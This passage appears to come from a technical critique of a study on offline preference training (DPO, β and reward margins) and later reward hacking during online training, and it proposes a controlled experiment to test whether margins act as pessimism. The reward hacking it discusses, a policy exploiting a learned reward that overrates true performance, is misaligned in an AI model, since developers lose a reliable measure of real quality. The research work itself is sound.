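The damage score is a bigger problem than the sample size. Dividing by a starting reward close to zero produces very large numbers, and the difference for the lowest β fell to about −3 million at one point. Starting rewards also differ between models, so the same rise in learned reward can count as much more damage for one model than for another. The difference was negative for most of training. The paper interprets this as the learned reward overestimating true performance, but under its own definition, a negative difference means that accuracy did better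 than the learned reward relative to where each started.

β changed the online stage as well, because the penalty for moving away from the offline model was proportional to it. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of conservative offline training.

The proposed mechanism also has weak support. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's output less varied, so it produces responses that the reward models score unreliably. But entropy, a measure of how varied the output is, was almost the same for the three offline models, at 0.81 to 0.82. In their appendix proof, they derive that entropy rises with β but then conclude the opposite. The reward models did disagree more at higher β, although the responses were slightly closer to their training data.

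The experiment varied β without a margin, and Sahoo and colleagues leave SimPO to future work. If the pattern holds up, it would cast doubt on the idea that right shifts are cautious. A right shift acts much like a lower β, so it might reduce later hacking by making the offline stage less conservative.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary m while holding KL divergence and response length fixed, and measure true reward on responses that the data cover poorly. Meng and colleagues, for example, tested larger γ values without holding either fixed, so the rise and fall in win rate could be due to pessimism or just to training that moved the policy further.

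Developers could start with a strong reward model as the true judge and have it label pairs with Bradley-Terry noise. They would choose which kinds of response appear in hundreds of comparisons and which in only a few. The rare kinds should include both good and bad responses, so that by luck some bad ones win and some good ones lose. They would then train with m = −1, 0 and 1 at several values of β, and compare runs that end with the same KL divergence and average length. Barla and colleagues found that DPO's evaluation loss picked out poor checkpoints, so developers should have the judge score the responses the policy writes, as well as checking how the policy ranks existing pairs.

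As shown earlier, m = 1 with β = 1 gives the same policy on a 70–30 pair as no margin with β = 0.59. On a pair where A wins nine times out of ten, these settings give log-odds of A over B of 3.1 with the margin and 3.7 without it. At equal KL divergence, a right shift might therefore protect slightly against overfitting to a response that won many comparisons by chance.

But it would shrink the gap just as much when A had won 900 of 1,000 comparisons, which luck can't plausibly explain. The experiment should therefore include rare and common comparisons with the same share of wins. If the right shift is a form of pessimism, it should lower the probability of lucky bad responses in the rare group and leave the common group nearly unchanged. If it affects both groups equally, it only redistributes how far the policy moves on each pair.

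The experiment also needs a run with a margin calculated from the number of comparisons, since that margin is pessimistic by construction. If even that run does no better on the rare responses, the setup is probably too insensitive to test a constant margin.
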